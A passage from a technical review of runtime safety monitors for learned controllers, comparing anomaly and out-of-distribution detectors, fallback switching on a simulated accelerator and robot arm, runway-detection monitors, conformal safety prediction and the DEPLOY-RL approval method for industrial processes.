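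Mittag and colleagues also ran the detectors on clean runs and labelled the last two-thirds of each run as anomalous. The Lyapunov detector still had an AUROC of 0.81, even though there was nothing to detect. When they repeated this check on all six tasks, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find anomalies in clean runs. The eight included PEDM and the detector that came first in the matched-time ranking.

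Earlier AUROC figures for these eight may therefore be too high. DEXTER and DEXTER+C passed the check, which makes their earlier results more credible. Nasvytis and colleagues also injected their anomalies at random times, but the step-counting detector would still get a perfect score on every run.

The clean twin shares the faulty run's random seed but not its later states. By step 300, a lander with a stuck engine may be lying on its side while its twin has landed normally, so a detector can score well by detecting the crash. On LunarLander, the best detector of stuck engines, with an AUROC of 0.92, was an estimate of how common each state is. It has no information about engine commands, and Mittag and colleagues attribute its success to the unusual states that the fault leads to. An alarm that depends on those states might come too late for a plant operator.

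### Fifteen detectors on six tasks

The six tasks are LunarLander, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), three simulated walking or running bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), and a small version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each task and fitted a separate set of detectors to each policy. They calculated statistical uncertainty across policies rather than time steps, because the thousands of steps under one policy are not independent tests.

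They started with nine kinds of anomaly and set the severity of each before running any detector, so that they could not choose settings that favoured a particular one. Of the 54 combinations of task and anomaly, 39 met their criteria. Only four anomalies met them on all six tasks, and the main results use these: noisy sensors, sensor readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck actuator.

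Their own detector, ACTI, pairs the forward model with a second network that predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. ACTI scores the difference between the two log-likelihoods, with the calibration and smoothing described above. The idea came from the physics of time reversal. A normal transition that is hard to predict should be hard to predict in both directions, so the difficulty should cancel.

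The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. "False positives" is the share of clean steps that exceed a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the steps after a fault. Delay uses a different threshold, which about 5% of clean steps exceed.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False positives | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Transition | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without the action | Change of state | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
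| PEDM | Transition | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | Window of states | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | State-action pair | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Occupancy | State-action pair | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |

ACTI's lead was largest for subtle faults. At the lowest of five severity levels, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM.

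The false-positive rates are higher than a plant could easily accept. In a system that acts every five minutes, a rate of 12.8% would mean about 37 false alarms a day. The threshold also depends on the scores after the fault, so an engineer could not set it in advance without examples of the fault.

The delays look short partly because the threshold is loose. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would raise its first after about 20 steps, so ACTI's average delay of 11.1 steps is only about twice as fast as chance. A smoothed score would take longer to raise an alarm by chance, because its false alarms come in clusters. DEXTER+C uses a threshold that limits the share of clean runs with a false alarm, rather than the share of clean steps, and took 132 steps on average.

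PEDM's results in the earlier LunarLander tests show how much depends on this choice. It had the best AUROC of the eight detectors but raised its first alarm after an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score in the held-out clean data. After a fault, most of its scores were higher than the clean twin's at the same moment, which is enough for a high AUROC, but they stayed below the threshold until late in the run.

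### Where the accuracy comes from

To find out which parts of ACTI mattered, Mittag and colleagues changed one at a time.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Average 20 steps instead of using 1 | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrate each time step separately | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Include the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Include the backward network | −0.002 | +2.2 |
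| Include the occupancy score | −0.001 | +4.7 |

The first two rows come from the middle severity level and the other three from all five levels.

The backward network, the original idea behind ACTI, did not help, and the difference in AUROC was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the backward network, the detector raised alarms about two steps sooner and did slightly better on a measure of how many alarms are correct. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that calibrating each time step may already remove the difficulty the backward network was meant to cancel.

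The ranking of detectors may reflect smoothing more than the models behind them. One of the fifteen, a plain forward model that scores each transition separately, had an AUROC of 0.911. The forward-only version of ACTI reached about 0.960 with much the same kind of model. The gap of 0.049 equals the combined effect of smoothing and per-step calibration in the table, though the match is partly coincidence because those effects come from one severity level. PEDM also scores one transition at a time, and Mittag and colleagues report no smoothed version of it, so it is unclear how much of ACTI's lead would remain if PEDM were smoothed too.

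At the middle severity level, lengthening the window from 1 to 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. How much that delay matters depends on the machine, so an engineer can't simply copy the window length from one system to another. For a humanoid robot that takes 50 readings a second, 6.2 steps last about an eighth of a second. For a cooling plant that acts every five minutes, they last about half an hour, and the full window covers an hour and forty minutes.

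### Odd choices and faulty equipment

Five of the nine anomalies corrupt the recorded sensor readings by adding noise, setting them to zero, shuffling their order, shifting them to a new level or delaying them. One makes an actuator repeat or hold an old command, and three change how far the state moves at each step. The policy may end up in unfamiliar states and respond to them strangely, but no test changes the policy itself or replaces it with one that makes different choices.

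The benchmark corrupts the readings in the record after a clean run has ended, so the corrupted readings never reach the policy. A real sensor fault would cause the controller to choose the wrong actions, and three of the four anomalies in the main results omit this effect.

In the three tasks with a fixed list of actions, Mittag and colleagues made 5% of the actions random, in both clean and faulty runs. The benchmark counts these random actions as normal, so it records a false alarm when a detector responds to one in a clean run.

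PEDM's original tests alter the actions directly, multiplying each one by a factor, adding noise to it or shifting it by a constant. Aljaafari and colleagues class these disturbances as changes in the environment's dynamics. They resemble a motor responding badly to a sensible command more than an optimizer proposing an unusual one.

A transition score also cannot be used to block an unusual action before it is taken, because computing the score requires the next state. In the load-and-flow example from the cooling section, the score would reveal the error that all ten models shared, but only after the water had warmed by 10°F.

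If the model had learned the correct effect of flow, it would have predicted the 10°F rise, and the transition score would have stayed low even though the plant was running a combination absent from its records. A model that predicts one step correctly may also become wrong as the plant moves further from familiar conditions.

### The occupancy score

Mittag and colleagues included the occupancy score to cover this gap. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of the state and action, joined into one list of numbers, from the clean data. The first section calculated a similar distance for a proposal of (2, −2). A high score means that the policy rarely visits this combination of state and action, even if the model can predict the result perfectly. Because the score does not need the next state, an engineer could use it to veto a proposal.

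On its own, the occupancy score ranked tenth of the fifteen, and adding it to ACTI delayed alarms without improving AUROC. These results are weak evidence against using the score on proposals, because no test combined an unfamiliar state-action pair with working sensors, actuators and dynamics, which is the case Mittag and colleagues designed it for.

The closest test uses delayed readings. The recorded state is up to ten steps old, while the recorded action is the policy's response to the current state. Each looks normal by itself, but they don't match. On Breakout, the AUROC was 0.48 for the Mahalanobis distance of the state alone, 0.62 for the occupancy score, 0.68 for ACTI, and 0.70 for ACTI with the occupancy score included. On LunarLander, including the action raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.52 to about 0.68.

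These gains are much larger than the average gain of 0.010 from including the action. They come from the only two tasks on which the delay met the criteria, and the recorded transitions are wrong as well as the pairs. Still, they suggest that including the action helps when the problem is how it combines with the state.

The average gain is probably small because the policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information for a detector that already receives the state. The old cooling controllers' records were uninformative for the same reason. Mittag and colleagues expect that the action might help more with policies whose choices vary more. A learned optimizer that departs from the operators' habits is a natural case to test, since its actions do not follow from the state as the recorded actions did.

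Researchers could build a better test from the runs with a stuck actuator. The benchmark's main log records the action that the policy commanded, which is normal in these runs even though its result is strange. A separate field records the action that the simulator executed. If the executed action replaced the commanded one in the main log, the same run would look like a controller choosing strange actions in a working machine. The first steps after the fault would be the most useful, because the state would still be familiar.

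Only two of the fifteen detectors, occupancy and ensemble disagreement, score a state-action pair without the next state. This test would measure how often each could have rejected the action before the simulated machine moved.

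## A particle accelerator: handing control to a fallback, and whether switching prevents harm

When a monitor rejects a learned controller's action, another controller has to take over. BCOOLER, for example, returned the chillers to fixed rules. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for a particle accelerator, with a fallback controller that needs no model of the machine.

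The simulated beamline has 22 quadrupole magnets, which focus the beam. A change in one magnet alters the beam downstream, so the controller has to tune all of them together. Poor settings can widen the beam until it hits the pipe wall.

A reinforcement learning policy reads the shape of the beam and sets all 22 magnet strengths at once. It trained in simulation on many different incoming beams and stops learning once it is in use. The fallback is bounded extremum seeking, which needs only a single measured score for the beam. It keeps varying the strengths by small, bounded amounts and drifts towards settings that improve the score. This can work even when the machine changes in unknown ways, but with 22 settings the search may be slow and end at a local optimum.

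### How the switch works

At each time step, a monitor selects one of the two controllers:

1. It takes the beam profile, which consists of the beam's horizontal and vertical radii and their slopes at 4,000 points along the beamline. That makes 16,000 numbers.
2. A neural network called an encoder compresses them into three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃.
3. The monitor calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance d² of these three numbers from the training data. It uses a standard normal distribution to describe the compressed training data, so the formula reduces to d² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃².
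4. If d² is at most a threshold τ, the learned policy sets the magnets. Otherwise extremum seeking does.

The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder, and the other half, the decoder, reconstructs the full profile from the three numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction error and pushes the compressed values towards a standard normal distribution. Saxena and Scheinker trained the pair on 680,000 simulated profiles. They also tried compressing to two numbers, but the reconstructions were worse and the compressed values were far from normally distributed, which would have made the distance misleading.

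Compression makes the Mahalanobis distance practical, since a covariance matrix for 16,000 numbers has about 128 million distinct entries. But the encoder may give an unfamiliar profile the same three numbers as a familiar one, as PCA can without the residual statistic Q. The autoencoder's counterpart to Q is its reconstruction error, which Saxena and Scheinker calculate but do not use in their switch.

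### The moved magnet

All the magnets stayed in place during training, so Saxena and Scheinker created an unfamiliar condition by moving one of them up to a metre along the beamline. As it moved, the simulated beam became uneven and much wider in places.

They then plotted the compressed values of 8,192 normal profiles and 128 profiles recorded during the move. The normal profiles formed a compact cloud, and the others traced a path out of it. The encoder had no information about the magnet's position, so the beam profile alone revealed the change.

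The evidence for the monitor is this visual separation. Distances were roughly 2 to 4 in the middle of the cloud and 5 to 6 when the magnet had moved furthest. The paper defines the score as a squared distance but does not specify whether the plotted values are squared. If the normal profiles followed the standard normal distribution exactly, 17% would have a squared distance above 5, so a threshold there would cause frequent false alarms. But only about one in 65,000 would have an unsquared distance above 5, so the same threshold would detect the largest magnet movements with very few false alarms.

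Saxena and Scheinker give no value for τ, no detection rate and no false-alarm rate. The 128 profiles come from a single movement of one magnet, so they are not independent tests. Above all, the switch never controlled the beam in this test. They leave that to future work, so it is not yet known whether switching would have kept the beam off the wall.

### Odd actions and early returns

The monitor scores the state, not the proposed action, so it would pass an unusual combination of magnet strengths if the beam looked normal. It would have to score the 22 proposed strengths together with the profile to reject such a combination.

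The training data could also cause false alarms. Saxena and Scheinker made the autoencoder's training profiles by randomly varying the magnet strengths around one setting that an expert had tuned. The policy was trained separately on a range of beamline configurations and incoming beams. The monitor could therefore flag a badly tuned beam as out-of-distribution and switch to the slower controller, even though the policy had learned to correct that beam.

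Switching back to the learned policy can also go wrong. Suppose a magnet moves and extremum seeking finds new magnet strengths that restore a normal-looking beam. The distance then falls below τ, and the learned policy takes over again, although it has no experience with the magnet in its new position. It could disturb the beam and trigger another switch. An engineer could prevent this cycle by requiring a person to restore the learned policy, as Trane did with BCOOLER.

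The fallback still depends partly on the policy, because extremum seeking starts from the magnet strengths that the policy recommends. This saves time if those settings are nearly right, but if the policy calculated them from an unfamiliar profile, the search starts from settings that the monitor has just rejected.

### Would freezing the robot have helped?

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested more directly whether a fallback could prevent harm. They trained a policy for a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. In normal conditions it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. They then made five changes to the task and recorded 100 runs with each. A run counted as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

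The fallback stopped moving the arm. For each dangerous run, Haider and colleagues recreated the starting conditions and applied the fallback one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until stopping the arm prevented the drop. This gave the latest step at which an alarm could still have helped.

They compared three detectors. In normal runs, 99% of steps stayed below each detector's threshold. One detector measured the distance to the nearest training state, another measured the errors of a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead, and the third was PEDM. The table shows the results for PEDM, which did best on average.

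| Change | Dangerous runs | Preventable by stopping | Alarm in time | Alarm in runs without a dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box already moving | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

Most of these differences did not show up in AUROC, the usual measure of detection. The nearest-neighbour detector and PEDM both had an average AUROC of 0.90, but on average the nearest-neighbour detector raised an alarm in time for 52% of dangerous runs and PEDM for 65%. With the sphere, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.97 but often raised its alarm only after the drop.

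With the moving box, the fallback was the main problem. Stopping the arm does not stop the box and could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops. The percentages appear to count all dangerous runs, including those that stopping could not have prevented, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 40% here. In the preventable cases, the arm had to stop an average of about 20 steps before the drop.

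Of the 500 changed runs, 302 had no dangerous drop. The rates in the table imply that PEDM raised an alarm in about three-quarters of these. This is partly because the threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, which adds up over a run. If the scores were independent from step to step, about 40% of normal 50-step runs would have at least one alarm.

Haider and colleagues did not let the detectors trigger the fallback, and they did not count cases where stopping would have caused harm. For an arm holding a box, a needless stop mostly means an unfinished task. The same fallback could be dangerous in a plant where heat keeps building up after the controller stops responding.

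### Familiar is not the same as safe

Even a perfect novelty detector can only separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. Switching to the fallback when it flags an action prevents harm only if that action would have been unsafe.

| | Action would be safe | Action would be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Silent, as it should be | Silent, and the harm goes ahead |
| Novel | Triggers needlessly | Triggers, and helps if the alarm is early enough and the fallback is safer |

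Haider and colleagues' changed runs belong in the bottom row. The top right cell is more worrying for a plant, because better novelty detection cannot fix it.

A familiar action can be unsafe for several reasons. Operators may have had a bad habit, such as running a pump in a range that wears out its bearings, and the habit would look normal in their records. The plant may have changed in a way that doesn't show in the current measurements or the proposed settings, such as scale narrowing a pipe. The model may also be wrong even where data is plentiful. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector that couldn't recognise one particular sign because its training settings were chosen for the best overall score.

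In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be judged by how many of the model's errors it stops. They call inputs the model gets wrong "out of model scope". This property depends on the particular model, unlike being OOD, which depends on the training data.

Guérin and colleagues tested the difference with image classifiers, because labelled images show exactly when a classifier is wrong. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar input and tested two networks on each pairing, which gave 54 cases. The unfamiliar inputs were images of new classes, images with altered brightness or sharpness, and images that an attacker had modified to fool the network. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar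 one.

Even this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the cases with new classes. All the missed errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the cases with altered or attacked images, and it also rejected many of those images that the network had classified correctly. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, ranking them by how well they detected novelty gave a different order from ranking them by how many errors they stopped.

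The share of errors a perfect novelty detector stops depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a model is wrong on every novel input and on 5% of familiar ones. If half of 10,000 inputs are novel, the detector stops 5,000 of 5,250 errors, or 95%. If only 1% are novel, the model makes 100 errors on novel inputs and 495 on familiar ones, and the same detector stops 17%. A test set with a large share of novel inputs can make a monitor look much more useful than it would be in a plant that rarely leaves familiar conditions.

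Judging a monitor by its errors is harder for control actions than for images. An image has a correct label, but once the monitor vetoes an action, nobody can observe what that action would have done. Haider and colleagues had a simulator, so they could replay the same run with and without the fallback. Operators of a real plant usually have to rely on indirect measures, such as the gap between predicted and measured temperatures for actions that the monitor allowed.

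### Monitoring conditions, novelty and the model

Engineers can monitor the operating conditions, the novelty of the input or the model's behaviour. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

- The operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against six ranges, such as a distance from the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. This is a limit check on the operational design domain.
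- The novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was in the extreme tails of its distribution in the training data.
- The model-behaviour monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in the training data and enclosed them in boxes. It rejected a detection whose values lay outside every box.

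The test used 2,212 ordinary synthetic images, and the same images with five kinds of corruption, such as fog or blur, at three levels of severity. Dario and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped closely with the true runway, and by this standard the network was wrong on 20% of the ordinary images.

Errors caught and correct results rejected were originally reported as shares of all images. The table converts them to shares of all errors and of all correct results, respectively. The figures for corrupted images are totals over all 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

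| Monitor | Errors caught, ordinary | Correct results rejected, ordinary | Errors caught, corrupted | Correct results rejected, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Novelty | 20% | 19% | 82% | 71% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 8% | 19% | 17% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of incorrect results as of correct ones. On ordinary images, the novelty monitor performed almost exactly at this chance level, the operating-conditions monitor did only slightly better, and the model-behaviour monitor did clearly better.

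Dario and colleagues describe the three monitors as complementary because together they caught nearly half the errors (48%). If each monitor had caught errors independently of the others, together they would have caught slightly more, 51%. So the monitors did catch different errors, but only to about the extent expected by chance. With the monitors, the network also lost 39% of its correct results.

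The ranking reversed on the corrupted images. The network was wrong on 41% of them, and the novelty monitor caught most of these errors, mainly because it rejected about three-quarters of all corrupted images. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images and the novelty monitor rejected every one. The model-behaviour monitor caught only 6% of those failures. It depends on the network's internal values, and Dario and colleagues suggest that the corruption disturbs these values too.

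The novelty monitor was therefore good at recognising unfamiliar conditions in which the network often failed, but poor at identifying the individual images that the network got wrong. It also caught only 16% of the errors caused by moderate frosted-glass blur. Like a limit check, it scored each property separately, and Dario and colleagues did not test a multidimensional score.

### Predicting the violation instead

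Another approach predicts harm directly, without first checking whether the situation is familiar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) motivates this approach with a simulated cart that balances a pole. After training a small neural network to control the cart, the researchers varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many of the new values, the cart's movements became very unlikely given the training data, yet the controller still kept the pole upright. Changing the pole's mass did little harm on average, but stronger gravity tended to make the controller perform worse.

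Their monitor needs a precise definition of safety. For a car that must stay at least 0.3 m from certain points on the walls, the safety margin is the smallest distance to any of those points over the next five steps, minus 0.3 m. A neural network predicts the car's path from its last five states, and the monitor calculates the margin along that path. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is less than a buffer C, which allows for prediction error.

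Because new conditions can break the exchangeability that ordinary conformal calibration needs, Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting C. The buffer is the quantile of recent prediction errors at level 1 − δₜ, and after each result the monitor updates

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005(0.1 − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the predicted margin was too high by more than C, and 0 otherwise. Each such miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the buffer larger. Each success raises δₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes balance one miss and the long-run miss rate settles at 10%.

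This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including data that an optimizer has chosen, but it only limits the average miss rate over time. With these settings, the miss rate after T steps is at most 10% plus 21/T. That allows 20.5% after 200 steps, the longest run in the wall test, and 11% after 2,100 steps, which would take just over a week in a plant that acts every five minutes. The guarantee also allows the misses to cluster just before a collision.

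In the wall test, a controller steered a small car using distance measurements from 21 laser beams. Lin and colleagues removed five beams to create an unfamiliar condition. In a second test, on a racetrack, the controller had trained with one other vehicle and then faced up to five.

| Monitor | Violations predicted, five beams missing | Alarms that were correct, five beams missing | Violations predicted, five other vehicles | Alarms that were correct, five other vehicles |
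|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a buffer | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Fixed conformal buffer | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive buffer | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive buffer and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

When beams were missing, the adaptive buffer alone caught no more violations than the fixed one. The large improvement came from retraining. The monitor saves stretches of driving that it predicted poorly, groups similar ones and trains an extra predictor for each group. As the car drives, the monitor uses the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent movements. It therefore still measures similarity to past data, but uses it to choose a predictor rather than to raise an alarm.

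The monitor needs the exact positions of the car and all the obstacles, which Lin and colleagues state as an assumption. It predicts the path from past states and doesn't take the controller's next action as an input. To veto an optimizer's proposals with this method, an engineer would have to add the proposed action to the predictor's input, and the predictor could then be wrong about the unfamiliar actions it was supposed to check.

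### Without examples of failure

The best argument for novelty detectors is that they need only records of normal operation. Haider and colleagues set all their thresholds without any data from the changed tasks. By contrast, for the missing-beam test, Lin and colleagues retrained their predictor on runs recorded under the new condition and gave 80% of the weight to runs that ended in a crash. A company cannot repeatedly crash a reactor or overheat a data centre to collect such examples. Novelty detectors also do not require anyone to define harm in advance, which is useful when the plant's engineers have not thought of the danger.

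Guérin and colleagues point out that engineers can also fit monitors aimed at model errors using only the training data, often with the same algorithms. But engineers need examples of errors to measure how many the monitor stops.

Engineers can also remove known failures from the data before fitting the monitor, so that fewer familiar but unsafe actions pass. Guérin and colleagues tried this with a monitor that draws boxes around a network's internal values, like the one in the runway test. Removing the training images that the network had misclassified raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. In a plant, engineers could leave out the actions that preceded emergency stops and limit violations. A monitor fitted to the remaining records would be more likely to reject those actions if an optimizer proposed them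 again.

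## Continuous industrial processes: testing a controller before it is deployed

Engineers can cause as many failures as they need in a simulator. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated failures to decide whether a trained controller should run a plant. The method deploys the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, the plant runs on a conventional controller, such as PID loops or model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions with a model of the plant.

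### Stress conditions and the search for the boundary

Engineers first write a "deployment contract" that specifies the expected distribution of conditions, the highest acceptable probability of failure (ε = 5%), the tolerated probability of wrongly deploying a controller (α = 10%) and the fallback controller. In the tests, 70% of the distribution was normal operation and 30% was stress, such as sensor noise, delay and drift.

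Each simulated run under a condition x gets a score:

f(x) = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2r)

Here v is the rate of limit violations, c measures the worst 5% of outcomes, and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. This standard is fairly lenient. An eight-hour run just passes if all three terms are 0.2, even though it could spend about an hour and a half outside the limits. That may be tolerable for paper moisture but not for reactor pressure.

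Most randomly chosen conditions are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so simulating them adds little information about where failures begin. Jang and colleagues therefore search for conditions near the boundary. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested condition. The next simulation uses the condition with the highest value of

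−|μ(x) − 0.8| + 2σ(x) + γw(x)

The first term favours conditions near the boundary, the second favours uncertain ones, and w favours ones common in the contract. The third term can dominate because, after scaling, the first ranges from −1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 2, while w can reach 5 and γ rises from 0.5 towards 2. A very common condition far from the boundary can therefore outrank a rare one on it.

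### Keeping hard cases out of the risk estimate

Suppose a controller fails in 3% of the conditions in the contract. A search near the boundary might find failures in 60 of 152 runs, and an engineer who took that share as the risk would overestimate it at 39%. A search that concentrates on one boundary could also miss a second region of failures and make the controller look safer than it is.

Jang and colleagues avoid this bias by using the search runs only to compute summary features, such as the recovery statistics. A small neural network, trained on 200 other controllers, turns these features into a predicted risk p̂. They use another 500 controllers for calibration, each of which goes through its own search and then through fresh runs drawn at random from the contract. The label y is 1 (unsafe) if more than 5% of the fresh runs fail, and 0 otherwise. Because every controller goes through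 the same search procedure and no search run affects a label, the search does not make the calibration controllers systematically different from a new one.

The labels still contain some error. If each controller is tested with 500 fresh runs, the number that Jang and colleagues consider sufficient, a controller with a true failure rate of 6% would be labelled safe about one time in five.

### The bound and the three-way rule

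The conformal calibration uses controllers instead of individual readings. Each calibration controller gets the score

s = max(0, y − p̂)

With 500 scores and α = 10%, the margin q is the 451st smallest score. The upper bound on the new controller's risk is p̂ + q, and the rule is:

- Deploy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05.
- Reject if p̂ > 0.05.
- Otherwise abstain.

If the rule deploys an unsafe controller, then p̂ is at most 0.05 − q, so that controller's score is at least 0.95 + q, which is greater than q. If the new controller is exchangeable with the calibration controllers, its score exceeds q with probability at most 10%. The probability that a controller is both unsafe and deployed is therefore at most 10%.

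Jang and colleagues don't report p̂ or q for any controller, so a worked decision has to assume them. Suppose that 60 of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe and that q is 0.02:

| Predicted risk p̂ | Upper bound p̂ + q | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | Deploy |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | Abstain |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | Reject |

A q of 0.02 is surprisingly hard to get. Every safe controller scores 0 and every unsafe one scores 1 − p̂. With 440 safe controllers, the 451st smallest score is the 11th smallest among the unsafe ones, so the network's predicted risk must have been at least 0.98 for 11 unsafe controllers. If p̂ were an accurate failure rate, a controller that fails in 8% of runs would have a p̂ of 0.08 and a score of 0.92. Then q would be far above 0.05, and the rule would never deploy anything.

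If only 40 of the 500 were unsafe, q would be 0 and the rule would never abstain. The 10% guarantee would also mean little, because deploying every controller would be wrong only about 8% of the time. For the rule to produce all three decisions, q must be above 0 and at most 0.05. This requires p̂ to be close to 1 for many unsafe controllers, as if it were the probability that a controller is unsafe, but the rule compares p̂ with ε, a limit on the failure rate.

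The guarantee also limits unsafe deployments as a share of all decisions, not as a share of deployments. If the rule deploys 20% of controllers, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding the 10% bound.

The other weak point is the assumption that the submitted controller is exchangeable with the calibration controllers, which came from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each. An engineer who tries 50 controllers and submits the one with the lowest predicted risk breaks this assumption, because selection favours controllers whose risk the network underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, now affecting the choice of controller.

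### Results on two simulated processes

The first test process was a digital twin of a paper machine with 18 sensors and three actuators, where the paper's weight had to stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The second was the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 52 measured variables, 12 variables that the controller can set, and 21 kinds of disturbance. Jang and colleagues compared their method with 14 baselines: four conventional controllers, five learned ones, and five other methods for deciding whether to deploy. The table includes three of those last five. Wrong deployments are the share of deployed controllers that were unsafe, measured after adjusting each method's threshold so that it abstained in 15% of cases. The abstention column shows the rates before this adjustment.

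| Method | Wrong deployments | Abstentions | Search runs per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.8% | 11.4% | 152 |
| Boundary search without contract weights | 7.2% | 16.4% | 185 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 8.8% | 18.6% | 280 |
| Ensemble of networks | 8.2% | 20.2% | 320 |

Without the adjustment, DEPLOY-RL's rate of wrong deployments was 4.4% overall, with 3.7% for papermaking and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman. The rate rose to 8.2% without the contract weights, 12.0% without active search and 16.4% without the option to abstain. Abstaining also carries risk, because the fallback is a more cautious version of a robust MPC controller, and the original controller had a failure rate of 11.2% in the same comparison.

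The claim of needing about half as many runs holds against the methods in the last two rows, but the saving over the closest method is 18%. These counts also exclude the 250,000 simulated runs needed to label the calibration controllers, at 500 runs each.

A much simpler test would need about the same number of runs per controller. An engineer could draw 153 conditions at random from the contract and approve the controller if it failed in no more than three. A controller that fails in 5% or more of conditions would pass less than 5% of the time, whereas one that fails in 1% would pass 93% of the time. This test needs no calibration controllers. The boundary search, however, locates the failures, which helps engineers fix them.

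Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, also count a single controller's successes. They calculate the probability that its true success rate meets a requirement, and use that probability to decide whether to approve the controller, reject it or continue testing. They point out that 10 successes in 10 landings and 200 in 200 give the same observed success rate but very different confidence. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand and the requirement is 95%, the probability of meeting it is 43% after the 10 landings and over 99.99% after the 200. After 96 successes in 100 landings, it is only 57%, so testing would have to continue. Their calculation assumes independent runs, and they warn that adaptively chosen tests would need a different calculation.

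### Conditions outside the contract

Nobody has tried DEPLOY-RL on a real plant. Jang and colleagues checked the papermaking twin against held-out production records, but they describe the guarantees as relative to the simulator and the contract. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, wrong deployments rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% mismatch, the figure reached 19.4%, or 9.2% with repeated recalibration.

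A condition missing from the contract can raise the failure rate more than these averages suggest. Suppose a controller fails in 3% of runs under the listed conditions but always fails when a certain filter clogs, which nobody listed. If the filter is clogged in 10% of runs, the true failure rate is 12.7%, and no number of test runs drawn from the contract would reveal it.

The simulator is another source of shared error. If engineers train and test a controller in the same simulator, training favours actions that work better in the simulator than they would in the plant, and the test won't reveal the difference. DEPLOY-RL scores whole runs and never measures how far an action is from those in the plant's records, so an untried combination of settings counts as a success if the simulated result is good.

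A monitor that checks individual proposals is therefore still necessary after approval. Even if the simulator were perfect, a controller at the 5% limit would fail in one eight-hour run out of 20, or about once a week in continuous operation. Approval does not show which run will fail. With only a monitor, engineers would not learn the controller's failure rate until it was running the plant.

### Shadow mode

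Jang and colleagues recommend first running a new controller in shadow mode, where it only logs its proposals, as the hotel controller did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step between simulator tests and a limited deployment with guardrails. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, includes a shadow phase in its plan for moving controllers out of simulation.

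CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, planned to run an optimizer for a chilled-water plant of the Large Hadron Collider in shadow mode for a couple of months. *Energy-Optimal Predictive Controller for Chiller-Based Cooling Plants of Accelerator Facilities*, by Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues, describes the optimizer, which uses neural networks to model the chillers and cooling loads. Every 30 minutes it chooses which chillers to run, and every five minutes it adjusts temperatures. The researchers wanted the trial to provide feedback, allow fine-tuning and help train operators. They reported an 11.4% energy saving in simulation, but had no shadow-mode results when they wrote the paper.

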